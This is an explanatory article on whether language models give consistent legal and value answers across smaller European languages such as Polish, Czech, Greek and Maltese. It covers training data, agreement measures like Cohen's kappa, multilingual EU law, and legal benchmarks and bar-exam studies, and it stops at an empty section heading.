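# Consistency of language models' legal and value judgments across smaller European languages

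## What counts as the same answer in another language

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a language model gives the same answer to the same question asked in two languages. A single model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually serves users in dozens of languages. In the European Union, which has 24 official languages, a tenant in Athens or a patient in Warsaw can take legal and moral questions to the same model as an English speaker, but few of them can check whether the English speaker got the same answer.

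Researchers test consistency with paired questions: they ask a model the same question in two languages and keep everything else constant. Smaller European languages, such as Polish, Czech, Greek, Lithuanian and Maltese, are those with far less text online than English, German, French or Spanish. Polish counts as smaller by this measure, although roughly 40 million people speak it.

Some differences between replies in two languages are correct, because the law differs between countries. Identical replies can also both be wrong, and models vary their answers even when the language stays the same.

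### How models learn, and from which languages

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, piece by piece. When a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the right continuation more likely. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant.

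In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and show a certain character. They give it sample requests with good replies to imitate, and they reward replies that people prefer and penalise those they don't. What a model can say about Czech rental law therefore depends heavily on pretraining text, while its tendency to decline certain requests comes mostly from post-training.

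The web text available for training language models contains far more English than smaller European languages. The survey company W3Techs, in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), put English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, against 1.8% for Polish, 0.9% for Czech and 0.4% for Greek. The English figure is disputed. In *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), OBDILCI, which studies linguistic diversity online, found English on only 22% of pages across the million most visited sites. OBDILCI designed its language detector to account for multilingual sites, and argues that older methods favour English because they neglect these sites. The two figures also measure different things, since W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages.

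Even if the lower figure is right, developers do not train on the web as it stands. Many start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The organisation behind it acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Developers then filter and weight what they collect. Few publish the resulting mix, but *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full count for a multilingual encoder, a type of model that analyses text but does not write replies. Of the 6.11 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), 4.12 trillion were English and 44 billion were Polish, or about 93 English tokens for every Polish one.

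| Language | Share of websites, August 2026 (W3Techs) | Share of training tokens (*MrBERT*) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 67.4% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| German | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| French | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Polish | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Czech | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Greek | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Lithuanian | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Maltese | not listed | 0.03% |

The two columns rank the languages differently. Greek has about a quarter of Polish's share of websites but more tokens than Polish in the encoder's training data. Web shares are only a rough guide to what any one model has learned from, because developers choose how much of each language to include and tokenizers split words into more tokens in some languages than in others.

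Older chat models had training data more heavily weighted toward English. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces Meta's breakdown of the data for Llama 2 (2023). It lists English at 89.70%, Polish at 0.09% and Czech at 0.03%, with no entry for Greek or Lithuanian.

Developers of models for European languages also rely heavily on English data. EuroLLM is a family of open models for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. In *EuroLLM-9B*, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) made English half of the data in the first and longest phase of pretraining, because both web text and high-quality text are predominantly English. They cut its share to 32.5% in the later phases. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a post-training collection of about 10.6 million examples for a larger model in the family. English makes up 60% of the collection, code, mathematics and science make up 20%, and all the other languages make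 up the remaining 20%.

### Three kinds of output

A person who asks a chatbot about abortion in Poland may get a statement of the law, a refusal to take sides or a value judgment, sometimes all in one reply. Each needs its own test of whether the answer is the same in another language.

A statement of law is true or false for a given country on a given date. If the question names the country, the Polish and English replies should match in substance, though their wording, length and examples can differ. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If the question doesn't name a country, two different answers may both be right. Matching replies can still be wrong, because a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it in both languages. A test of legal information therefore needs an answer key from the statute as well as a comparison between replies.

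A refusal is a reply that declines to answer or to take a position. Whether a refusal is correct depends on the harm the request could do and on the developer's policy, not on a statute. If a model explains in English how to contest an eviction but declines the same request in Czech, the Czech reply is an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. The opposite failure, where the model refuses a dangerous request in English but fulfils it in Greek, is usually more serious.

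Some differences in refusal between languages are defensible. A model that handles Maltese poorly may serve a user better by declining to interpret a Maltese contract, and explaining why, than by confidently misreading it. A request may also be lawful in one country and criminal in another, but in that case whether the model refuses should depend on the country, not the language.

Value judgments are harder to assess because no statute answers a question like "Is abortion morally acceptable?" and people within any one country disagree about it. A difference between languages therefore cannot be an error of fact, but it can still be a fault. If a model tells users in Polish that abortion is wrong and users in English that it is a woman's own choice, each time as its own considered view, neither group can tell that the answer depended on the language of the question. A difference is easier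 to justify when the user has asked what people in a particular country tend to think, because the reply then describes their views and can be accurate or inaccurate. Whether a model's own judgments should follow the prevailing values of the people who speak a language is contested.

Translation can blur the distinction between legal and value judgments. "Do women have a right to abortion?" may be a question about the law or about morality. A translator who settles on one reading changes the question, and a researcher may then mistake the effect of the translation for an inconsistency in the model.

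### Language is not jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the country or legal order whose law applies to a question. The language of a question can be a misleading clue to its jurisdiction.

EU countries share some rules, such as the right to cancel an online purchase, so the language of the question should hardly affect the answer. Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), a consumer who buys from a trader at a distance has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from the day the buyer takes possession of them. Article 4 bars member states from keeping or introducing stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive itself allows it. Shoppers in Warsaw, Prague, Athens and Valletta therefore have the same basic right, and a model that doesn't describe it the same way in all their languages, for example by telling one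 shopper 14 days and another ten, has made a mistake.

The exceptions are also common to all member states, and they are a better test of a model than the standard period. The right does not cover goods made to the buyer's specifications, goods that spoil quickly, or sealed software that the buyer has opened. The European Union's *Returns*, a guidance page that officials last checked in April 2026, also excludes concert tickets and purchases from private individuals. If the trader does not tell the buyer about the right, the directive extends the period by up to 12 months. Member states can vary the length of the period only by allowing 30 days for contracts that result from unsolicited visits to a consumer's home or from sales excursions, so ordinary online orders are unaffected.

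Even in this example, someone who asks in English about returning a pair of shoes, without mentioning a country, may live in Ohio, where the directive doesn't apply. For a fair comparison, the question has to state that the purchase took place in the EU.

Each European country sets its own abortion law. The Center for Reproductive Rights reviewed the law in 49 European countries for *Europe Abortion Laws 2025* (2025) and found that 43, including Czechia, Greece and Cyprus, allow abortion on request, at least in early pregnancy. The Center campaigns for legal access, but its survey is based on primary legal sources. Poland permits abortion only when the woman's life or health is in danger or when the pregnancy began with rape or another sexual offence. Malta permits it only when the woman's life is in danger. Euronews (2025) also reported that both countries largely criminalise abortion.

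In March 2026, the Center for Reproductive Rights still described Poland's abortion law as highly restrictive in *Council of Europe Committee of Ministers Urges Poland to Guarantee Effective Access* (2026). It reported that the Committee had urged Poland to make even lawful abortions accessible in practice. A model can therefore list the legal grounds for abortion correctly and still give a misleading picture of patients' access to it in hospitals.

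The question "Can I get an abortion on request?" has a different answer in Warsaw than in Prague. If a model answers no in Polish and yes in Czech, both answers may suit the people who asked. But a model that infers a user's country from her language would misinform a Polish woman who lives in Prague and writes in Polish, because she can use Czech services under Czech law. When the question names the country, the answer should be the same in every language. The answer to "Does Polish law allow abortion on request?" is no in Polish, Czech, Greek and English.

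Greek is an official language of both Greece and Cyprus, two EU member states with their own legislatures and courts. A tenant who asks in Greek how much notice a landlord must give has therefore not told the model which country's law applies. The European Union's consumer directive does not provide a common rule, since Article 3 excludes contracts for renting a home. A model can answer soundly by asking where the flat is, or by giving the rule for each country and labelling it. If it assumes Greek law without saying so, its answer may suit most people who write in Greek but be wrong for a tenant in Nicosia.

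Researchers should name the jurisdiction in both versions of a paired question if they are testing what a model knows about the law, and in neither if they are testing what it assumes about the user. If they name it in only one version, they can't tell an error about the law from a reasonable guess about the country.

### Measuring agreement

Simple agreement is the share of paired questions on which the two answers match. In an invented example, a model answers the same 100 yes/no questions in English and Polish. It answers yes to 60 in English and 52 in Polish, and the two answers match on 88, so simple agreement is 88%. These totals imply that the model answers yes in both languages to 50 questions, no in both to 38, yes only in English to 10, and yes only in Polish to 2.

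| | Polish: yes | Polish: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: yes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| English: no | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Simple agreement is 88%, but this figure counts every mismatch equally, so it doesn't show their direction. In ten of the 12 mismatches, the model answered yes in English and no in Polish. If the questions were about tenants' rights, Polish users would be told "no" more often than English users, which would matter more to them than the overall score.

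Some of the 88% would arise by luck. Suppose the answers in the two languages had nothing to do with each other but kept the same proportions of yes and no. Both would be yes in 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312 of cases and both no in 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192, so the expected agreement is 0.504. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the answers actually cover:

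kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.76

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. If a model answered yes to 95 of 100 questions in each language and the answers matched on 92, simple agreement would be 0.92, but expected agreement would already be 0.905 and kappa only about 0.16. This problem often arises in tests of refusals, because a model that answers almost every request will give matching results across languages most of the time, however it handles the difficult requests.

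Neither measure separates the effect of language from a model's ordinary inconsistency. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. Researchers therefore need repeat agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when they ask it the same question twice in one language. Suppose the researcher in the example runs the English questions again and the model matches 94 of its earlier answers. The English–Polish figure of 88 is 6 points below that baseline, so language accounts for about 6 of the 12 points of disagreement.

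This subtraction assumes that the model is as consistent in Polish as in English. If it matched its own Polish answers on only 90 questions, the fairer baseline would be the average of 94 and 90, and the effect of language would shrink to 4 points. The average is the right choice because, if the model answers yes to a question with probability p in English and q in Polish, and each run is independent, the average of the two repeat agreements minus the agreement between the languages equals (p − q)². This is zero when the language doesn't change the probability of a yes, and it grows as p and q move apart.

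With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on a figure of 88% is about 6 points in either direction, as large as the language effect in the example. To be confident of a gap that size, a researcher would need several hundred questions, or many repeated runs of each one.

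## Legal tasks in Greek, Polish, Maltese and twelve other languages

EU law is convenient for testing cross-lingual consistency because each rule exists in 24 official language versions. A researcher can show a model the same regulation in English, Greek and Maltese without hiring a translator, and the rule does not vary by country as abortion law does.

### One rule in 24 wordings

All 24 language versions of an EU law have equal legal status, although officials draft most laws in English and translators then produce the other versions. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, traces this principle of equal authenticity to two sources. For the EU treaties, Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union lists the 24 languages and makes the text in each equally authentic. For regulations and directives, the written rules require only that the EU draft and publish them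 in the official languages, but the Court of Justice of the European Union declared in its 1982 *CILFIT* judgment that all language versions of EU legislation are equally authentic.

Translators make mistakes, so the language versions of a law sometimes contradict each other. When a passage is unclear, the Court compares it with the other versions and, if they diverge, looks for the meaning that fits the purpose and structure of the law. It does not treat the English draft as the original.

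Van der Jeught (2026), in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, analyses *On Air Media*, which the Court decided on 9 October 2025. Romania had given two companies pandemic subsidies of about €1,945 each. Firms already in financial difficulty at the end of 2019 were not eligible, but an EU regulation exempted some small and medium-sized firms from one of the tests of difficulty. This exemption covered firms that had existed for "at least" three years in the Romanian version, but for less than three years in the other languages. The two companies were 13 and 18 years old, so they qualified under the Romanian text but not under the others.

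The European Commission corrected the Romanian text in 2021, more than six years after the regulation took effect, and the Romanian authorities then asked for the money back. The Court held that the correction applied from the day the original regulation entered into force, since the rule had to mean the same everywhere. But it let the companies keep the subsidies because the Romanian wording had been clear and they had no reason to check it against other languages.

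People who rely on the version of a law in their own language sometimes lose. The Dutch farmer Dirk Endendijk tethered calves with rope, while the Dutch version of a directive mentioned only chains. In 2008 the Court cited the German, English, French and Italian versions, which use a general word for a tether. Its reading meant that Endendijk had committed an offence.

A language model can therefore give bad legal advice even when it accurately follows one language version of a law. A model trained on the uncorrected Romanian text could produce advice in Romanian that an old firm qualified and advice in English that it did not, and the inconsistency would come from the translation. A researcher who takes an answer key from a single version also copies that version's errors. Such errors are not rare. Van der Jeught (2026) cites a 2023 count in which 40% of the consolidated versions of directives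 (texts that merge a law with its later changes) concerned corrections, almost all of them to one or more particular language versions.

### The languages, models and tasks

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested four models on legal texts, many of them official EU translations. The fifteen languages were Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Maltese, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai and Turkish.

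The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two open Llama models from Meta with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers chose them partly because they were free or cheap to use. Gemini 1.5 Flash did most of the tasks. No task covered all fifteen languages.

Five of the seven datasets are legal:

- MultiEURLEX contains EU laws. The model had to assign topics to each one from a list of 567.
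- EUROPA contains judgments of the Court of Justice, for which the model had to produce key phrases.
- Eur-Lex-Sum contains EU laws for the model to summarise.
- Online Terms of Service contains clauses from companies' consumer contracts. The model had to call each one clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair.
- LEXam contains questions from 340 law exams, some open and some with four options. It exists only in English and German.

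The other two test general language ability. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question about a short passage.

The researchers counted correct answers on tasks that had fixed answers. They scored topic labels with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human-written summary. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the key phrases and the answers to the open exam questions and passage questions with reference answers and scored them from 1 to 5.

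The researchers also altered the texts in LEXam, XNLI and XQuAD to test how well the models handled messy input. They replaced 15% or 30% of the words with others that BERT, an older language model, predicted would fit the context. For LEXam, they also inserted random characters to imitate typing and scanning errors.

### Results for the smaller languages

| Task and measure | Model | English | Greek | Bulgarian | Maltese | Polish |
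|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of EU laws (F1, 0–1) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | – |
| Key phrases for EU judgments (grader, 1–5) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.77 | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.79 | – |
| Fairness of contract clauses (accuracy) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% | – | – | – | 65% |
| Summaries of EU laws (ROUGE, 0–1) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs (accuracy) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 70% | 67% | – | – |
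| Sentence pairs (accuracy) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 52% | 45% | 47% | – | – |
| Passage questions (grader, 1–5) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.94 | 4.73 | – | – | – |

Gemini's scores on legal tasks in the smaller languages are mostly close to its scores in English. Maltese is level with English on both tasks that include Maltese. Greek is clearly behind English only on key phrases, by 0.45 points. The topic scores are of little use for comparing languages, because Gemini did badly in all of them.

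Llama's summaries score much lower on ROUGE in Greek and Bulgarian, but the researchers used only 25 documents per language, and ROUGE measures shared words rather than shared meaning. When they compared meaning instead, Greek moved from the bottom to first place and Polish fell to last. Greek and Bulgarian are the only languages in the test with a non-Latin alphabet, so the way the scoring software handles other alphabets may partly explain their low ROUGE scores.

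In the contract task, the gap between Polish and English depended on the instructions. With a basic instruction, Gemini labelled about 52% of the clauses correctly in Polish and 44% in English. Many of its errors were lenient, such as calling a potentially unfair clause fair. When the researchers told it to judge only the effect on users' rights and not to hesitate to use a strong label, accuracy rose to 65% in Polish and 66% in English. With 300 clauses per language, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the final 1-point gap could easily be chance.

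### How far the general findings hold

Ioannou and colleagues report that accuracy on legal reasoning was often below 50%, compared with more than 70% on general tasks. They compare LEXam, which uses law exam questions, with XNLI, which uses sentence pairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 48% of the multiple-choice exam questions correctly in English and 40% in German, and it scored 73% on the English sentence pairs. But guessing would score 25% on the exam questions and 33% on the sentence pairs, and the model scored below 70% on the sentence pairs in French, Bulgarian and Thai.

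The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% on the English exam questions and 51% on the German ones. Both scores rose, but the gap grew from 8 points to 23. This test included no smaller European languages, and it is the only one of the five that required legal reasoning at length.

The study also found English more stable than other languages, though not always more accurate. The researchers ran the sentence-pair test 25 times with Gemini and 30 times with the smaller Llama, so their measure of stability is much like repeat agreement. On unaltered text, Gemini was about as stable in Greek, French and Spanish as in English, and less stable in Bulgarian and Thai. Llama was unusually stable in Thai, but only because it nearly always labelled the second sentence as following from the first. Its accuracy there was 34%, about the same as guessing.

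Replacing words lowered the scores and narrowed English's lead. On passage questions, the English score fell from 4.94 to 3.88, below Thai at 4.13. On sentence pairs, Gemini's accuracy then differed by no more than 4 points across all six languages, although its answers still varied less from run to run in English. Random characters lowered scores less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiple-choice accuracy did not change in English and fell by 4 points in German.

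The word replacements are hard to interpret because a word that fits the context can also reverse the meaning, as "at least" did in the Romanian regulation. If the new word changes the correct answer, a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

Another finding is that scores rose with a language's syntactic similarity to English, meaning how closely its word order and sentence structure match. To combine tasks with different scales, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring language in each task 0 and the highest 1, and placed the others in between:

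combined score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This rescaling exaggerates small differences. On contract clauses, Italian scored 0.61, Polish 0.65 and English 0.66, so Italian gets 0 and Polish gets 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Neither Italian nor Polish appears in any other Gemini task, so this 4-point gap determines both their positions. The researchers acknowledge this distortion. They had no such explanation for why Maltese scored well despite having the lowest syntactic similarity to English of the languages they compared.

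The trend on sentence pairs alone is based on six languages, and Greek does not fit it. Thai, the weakest of the six, probably also has less training text than the others, so the pattern could be due to grammar, the amount of training text, or both.

Gemini's average lead of about 24 points over the smaller Llama model also comes from a sentence-pair task that doesn't involve law. Gemini led by 21 points in English, 25 in Greek and 20 in Bulgarian, while both models scored only 3 to 7 points lower in Greek or Bulgarian than in English. For a Greek user, the choice of model would therefore have mattered far more on this task than the choice between Greek and English.

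### Equal scores can hide different answers

Similar accuracy in two languages does not show that a model gives the same answers in both. Gemini labelled 198 of 300 contract clauses correctly in English (66%) and 195 of 300 in Polish (65%). If the clauses were the same in both languages, Gemini could have been right in one language and wrong in the other on as few as 3 clauses or as many as 207. The figure would be 3 if all 195 clauses it got right in Polish were among the 198 it got right in English, and 207 if the two sets overlapped as little as possible, sharing only 93 clauses. If errors in the two languages were independent, it would be about 136, or 45% of the clauses.

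Two wrong answers can also differ, since there are three labels. Measuring the model's consistency would require comparing its answers clause by clause, using simple agreement or kappa. Ioannou and colleagues report only separate scores for each language, but their published software saves every answer, so the comparison would take little extra work.

### Official translations and citizens' questions

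People rarely write in the language of EU law. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, Somssich (2025) describes how EU translators create a legal language alongside the national one, finding or inventing words for things that exist only in EU law, such as "flexicurity" and the "European semester". Directives often use general terms for matters like ending a contract or claiming under a warranty, which national lawmakers then translate into their own legal vocabulary. A buyer in Budapest whose washing machine has broken will probably describe the problem in everyday Hungarian rather than in EU or national legal terms.

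Tests based on EU texts may also overstate models' ability in the smallest languages. The texts are public, so developers have probably included many of them in pretraining. Official translations probably make up an unusually large share of the Maltese text online, which might explain why models did so well in Maltese. If so, a good score on a Court judgment in Maltese is weak evidence that a model would correctly answer a question from a tenant in Valletta.

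The tasks in Greek, Bulgarian, Maltese and Polish also gave the model the text it needed. A model must understand Greek to label a Greek regulation, but it doesn't have to know the law. It needs that knowledge when someone asks a chatbot about a right to a refund, because people seldom paste in the statute. National exams test knowledge of the law more directly. Court decisions written in a country's own language, such as those in *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), at least avoid the wording of EU translations.

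### Do model graders treat languages alike?

If a model grader is more lenient in one language than another, its scores will differ even when the answers are equally good. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the key phrases an average of 3.79 in Maltese and 3.50 in French. The higher Maltese average is surprising because there is far more French text to learn from, and lenient grading in Maltese could be part of the reason.

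Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, cite earlier research that found more lenient ratings in languages with less text. Their own study, from November 2026, used 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. For each question, they showed a grader the correct answer and a wrong one separately, and asked whether each was correct. The content was the same in every language, so the verdicts should have been the same too.

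On average across the 22 other languages, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so 93.4% of the time, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B 85.7%. The languages included Czech, Slovak and Hungarian but not Polish, Greek, Bulgarian or Maltese. GPT-6.1 judged 96.3% of the answers correctly in Czech, against 97.3% in English. Qwen's accuracy dropped more, from 89.9% in English to 86.7% in Czech.

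The weaker graders erred in opposite directions. In seven languages with little text, including Welsh and Yoruba, Jev often accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. This happened with 8.25% of the answers it judged in those languages, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. Qwen more often rejected right answers that it had accepted in English. Jev would therefore tend to overrate a model's performance in such languages, and Qwen would tend to underrate it.

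When Liu and colleagues translated the grading instructions from English into the language of the question, Jev's accuracy on these questions changed by only 0.2 points. This lends some support to Ioannou and colleagues' decision to keep their grader's instructions in English.

The 97.8% is good evidence that a strong model can check multiple-choice answers in many languages. Part of the remaining 2.2% may be ordinary inconsistency, as there is no baseline for how often repeated checks agree. Grading free text is harder for models. Liu and colleagues also asked the graders to rate open-ended replies that people had already rated from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between GPT-6.1's ratings and the human ones (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.13 in Polish, 0.27 in Czech, 0.38 in Bulgarian and 0.46 in Greek. It was also only 0.38 in American English, so the weakness is not specific to smaller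 languages. They did not test Gemini 2.0 Flash, the older model that graded the Greek and Maltese key phrases.

### Newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models on legal tasks, but mostly in other languages. *CrossLex* (2026) tests GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese, Californian and German law. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests six models, including two versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the reasoning behind Romanian legislation. Romanian is the only smaller European language in that study. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) covers all 24 official EU languages with recent models such as Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its tasks are 14 games, not legal questions.

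The Greek, Bulgarian and Maltese scores on EU legal texts therefore mostly describe a Gemini model from 2024. Newer models would probably do better, but it is uncertain by how much, since Gemini 2.5 scored 26 points higher than Gemini 1.5 on the English exam questions and only 11 points higher on the German ones.

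## National law in Polish, Czech, Lithuanian and Greek

Leases, dismissals and inheritances fall mostly under national law. The EU texts that Ioannou and colleagues used exist in every official EU language, but a national statute usually has no official English version. Researchers have tested models on national law in Polish, Czech, Lithuanian and Greek mainly with court decisions and professional exams. The scores measure how well a model handles a country's law in that country's language, but not whether it would give the same answer in English.

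### Sorting court decisions

Volodymyr Ovcharov of the company LawRider built *Multi-Legal-Bench* from court decisions that Poland, Czechia, Lithuania, France and the Netherlands publish in online registries. The registries also record facts about each decision, such as the type of court that issued it, and *Multi-Legal-Bench* uses these as the correct answers. In most tasks, a model reads the first 6,000 characters of a decision and assigns it to a category. The instructions are in the language of the decision and ask for a one-word answer.

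Ovcharov ran the main tests on nine models. Seven ran through Amazon's cloud service: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Ovcharov did not test any OpenAI or Google models.

In one Polish task, models classify documents as orders (*postanowienie*), judgments (*wyrok*) or judgments with written reasons. There are 332 documents of each kind, so guessing would score 33%. The seven models on Amazon's service scored between 67% and 74%, and the two Claude models fell within that range. Polish courts print the word WYROK at the top of a judgment, so the text often contains the answer, a problem known as label leakage. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models understand Polish legal documents.

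Ovcharov measured the leakage with a keyword search that looks for the category names in the first 1,500 characters and, if it finds none, picks the most common category. The search scored 66%, and the seven models scored only 1 to 7 points higher.

Ovcharov then blanked out the category names, in all their grammatical forms, and ran the test again. The search's score fell to 33%, but the nine models still scored between 57% and 71%. They must have recognised many of the documents by other features, so their near-tie with the search did not mean they were only looking for the heading. Ovcharov thinks the hard part is telling a plain judgment from one with reasons. A system that recognised every order but treated all judgments as the same kind would get about two-thirds right, close to the models' scores.

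| Task | Keyword search | Search, names hidden | Nine models | Nine models, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish: form of judgment | 66% | 33% | 67–74% | 57–71% |
| Czech: form of judgment | 56% | 46% | 58–96% | 45–91% |
| Lithuanian: type of case | 49% | 25% | 73–99% | 50–96% |

Across these tasks and three similar ones in French and Dutch, hiding the names significantly lowered accuracy in 39 of 54 combinations of model and task. It also changed which model scored highest. In Lithuanian, Mistral Large 3 led with 99% when the names were visible, but Claude Sonnet 5 led by 7 points once they were hidden. Nemotron Super 3 fell from 77% to 50%.

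Some of the Lithuanian leakage came from the court website's header, which was collected with each document and stated the type of case. Removing the header cut the keyword search's score from 75% to the 49% in the table.

### Correct Czech that counted as wrong

In the Czech task, the model has to tell the Constitutional Court's judgments on the merits (*nález*) from its procedural resolutions (*usnesení*). The two are equally common, and a third category covers only two of the 666 documents. Claude Sonnet 5 scored a kappa of 0.91 (95.5% accuracy) and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.36 (57.8% accuracy).

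Haiku may understand Czech better than this suggests. It wrote more than one line in 370 of its 666 answers, and the scoring software read only the first line. The published figures give an idea of how much this mattered. Putting Haiku's accuracy and kappa into the formula for kappa gives the expected agreement, e:

0.36 = (0.578 − e) / (1 − e), so e ≈ 0.34

If Haiku had always chosen one of the two common categories, e would have been about 0.5. Because e was 0.34, only about 68% of its answers can have been in those categories. The rest either named the rare third category or couldn't be read by the software. About 85% of the answers in the two common categories were right (0.578 / 0.68). On the Polish task, where Haiku answered in one line, it scored 72%, slightly above Sonnet's 70%.

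An earlier version of *Multi-Legal-Bench* contained a worse scoring error. The instructions for the Czech task listed the options without accents, as "usneseni" and "nalez", and the software accepted only those spellings. Five of the seven models on Amazon's service answered in correct Czech, with accents, and the software marked them wrong. That version reported that the seven models scored between 0.3% and 75%, and that models could not make sense of the Czech categories without examples. Correcting the error raised scores by up to 90 points, to between 70% and 93%.

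Ovcharov withdrew several findings as a result. In the earlier version, giving the models three solved examples seemed to raise Czech accuracy by 36 points on average, probably because the examples contained the spelling that the software accepted. With correct scoring, the examples lowered accuracy by 2 points.

English uses almost no accents, so this error would not have affected an English test. A researcher comparing English with Czech would have seen a huge gap in scores caused entirely by the scoring software.

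Two other low scores in the benchmark may also be due more to the test than to the language. In one task, the models had to name the type of Polish court, and the seven on Amazon's service scored only 52% to 60%. The English answer options included both "common" and "ordinary", each correct for a third of the documents. Both are standard translations of *powszechny*, the Polish term for the courts that hear civil and criminal cases. A model that recognised every administrative court and guessed between "common" and "ordinary" would score about 67%.

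In another task, the models had to list the legal provisions linked to a decision. In Czech, all seven scored below 2 out of 100 without examples. With three examples, Llama 4 Maverick scored 50 and Llama 3.3 scored 5. Maverick could evidently find many of the provisions once it had examples of the kind of list the registry uses. Ovcharov also found that the rule for matching citations affected the scores more than the choice of model did.

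### Exams for Polish lawyers

*GAIus* (Matak and Chudziak, 2025) uses 146 questions about the Polish Civil Code from the 2021–2023 entrance exams for legal apprenticeships. Each question has three answer options. The paper also checks whether the model cited the right article of the Code.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 31% without help and 86% with a tool that searched the Code for the articles whose letters best matched the search phrase. With the tool, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo outscored GPT-4o without it. These models are now several generations old, but the size of the gain suggests that they could read Polish legal text much better than they could recall it.

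*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 entry exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join the chamber must pass a knowledge test and write a judgment. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters. They took the exam after the human candidates had finished, with the same time limits and one attempt each, and the official committee marked their work.

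The knowledge test has 50 questions. For the official attempt, the researchers gave the models a system that searched statutes, commentary and past rulings. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because it ran out of time after answering 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. The committee had expected more than 90%. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik could be due to chance.

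On 249 questions from earlier exams, the search system raised GPT-4.1's score from 78% to 88%, Claude's from 70% to 85% and Bielik's from 66% to 77%.

For the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on a fictional dispute. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and a serious legal error meant failure regardless of the score. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

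| Model | Knowledge test without documents | Written judgment: committee | Written judgment: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 64% | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o, the automated grader, would have passed them. The two disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, worth up to 30 points. The committee gave every model zero because the models cited articles that did not exist or did not apply, whereas GPT-4o gave each model 28. Their marks for language and style were much closer. The committee gave the models 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each an 8.

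GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional and at first impressed even the committee. On a closer reading, the members found that the model had invented a legal problem, an error that a person without legal training would be less likely to notice.

This is strong evidence against relying on GPT-4o to mark Polish judgments, but it comes from one case, three texts and a grader that was already dated. It also can't show whether language affected the result, since nobody marked English judgments in the same way. A newer model may not solve the problem, because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1's ratings of open-ended Polish replies barely tracked human ratings.

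### The Greek bar exam

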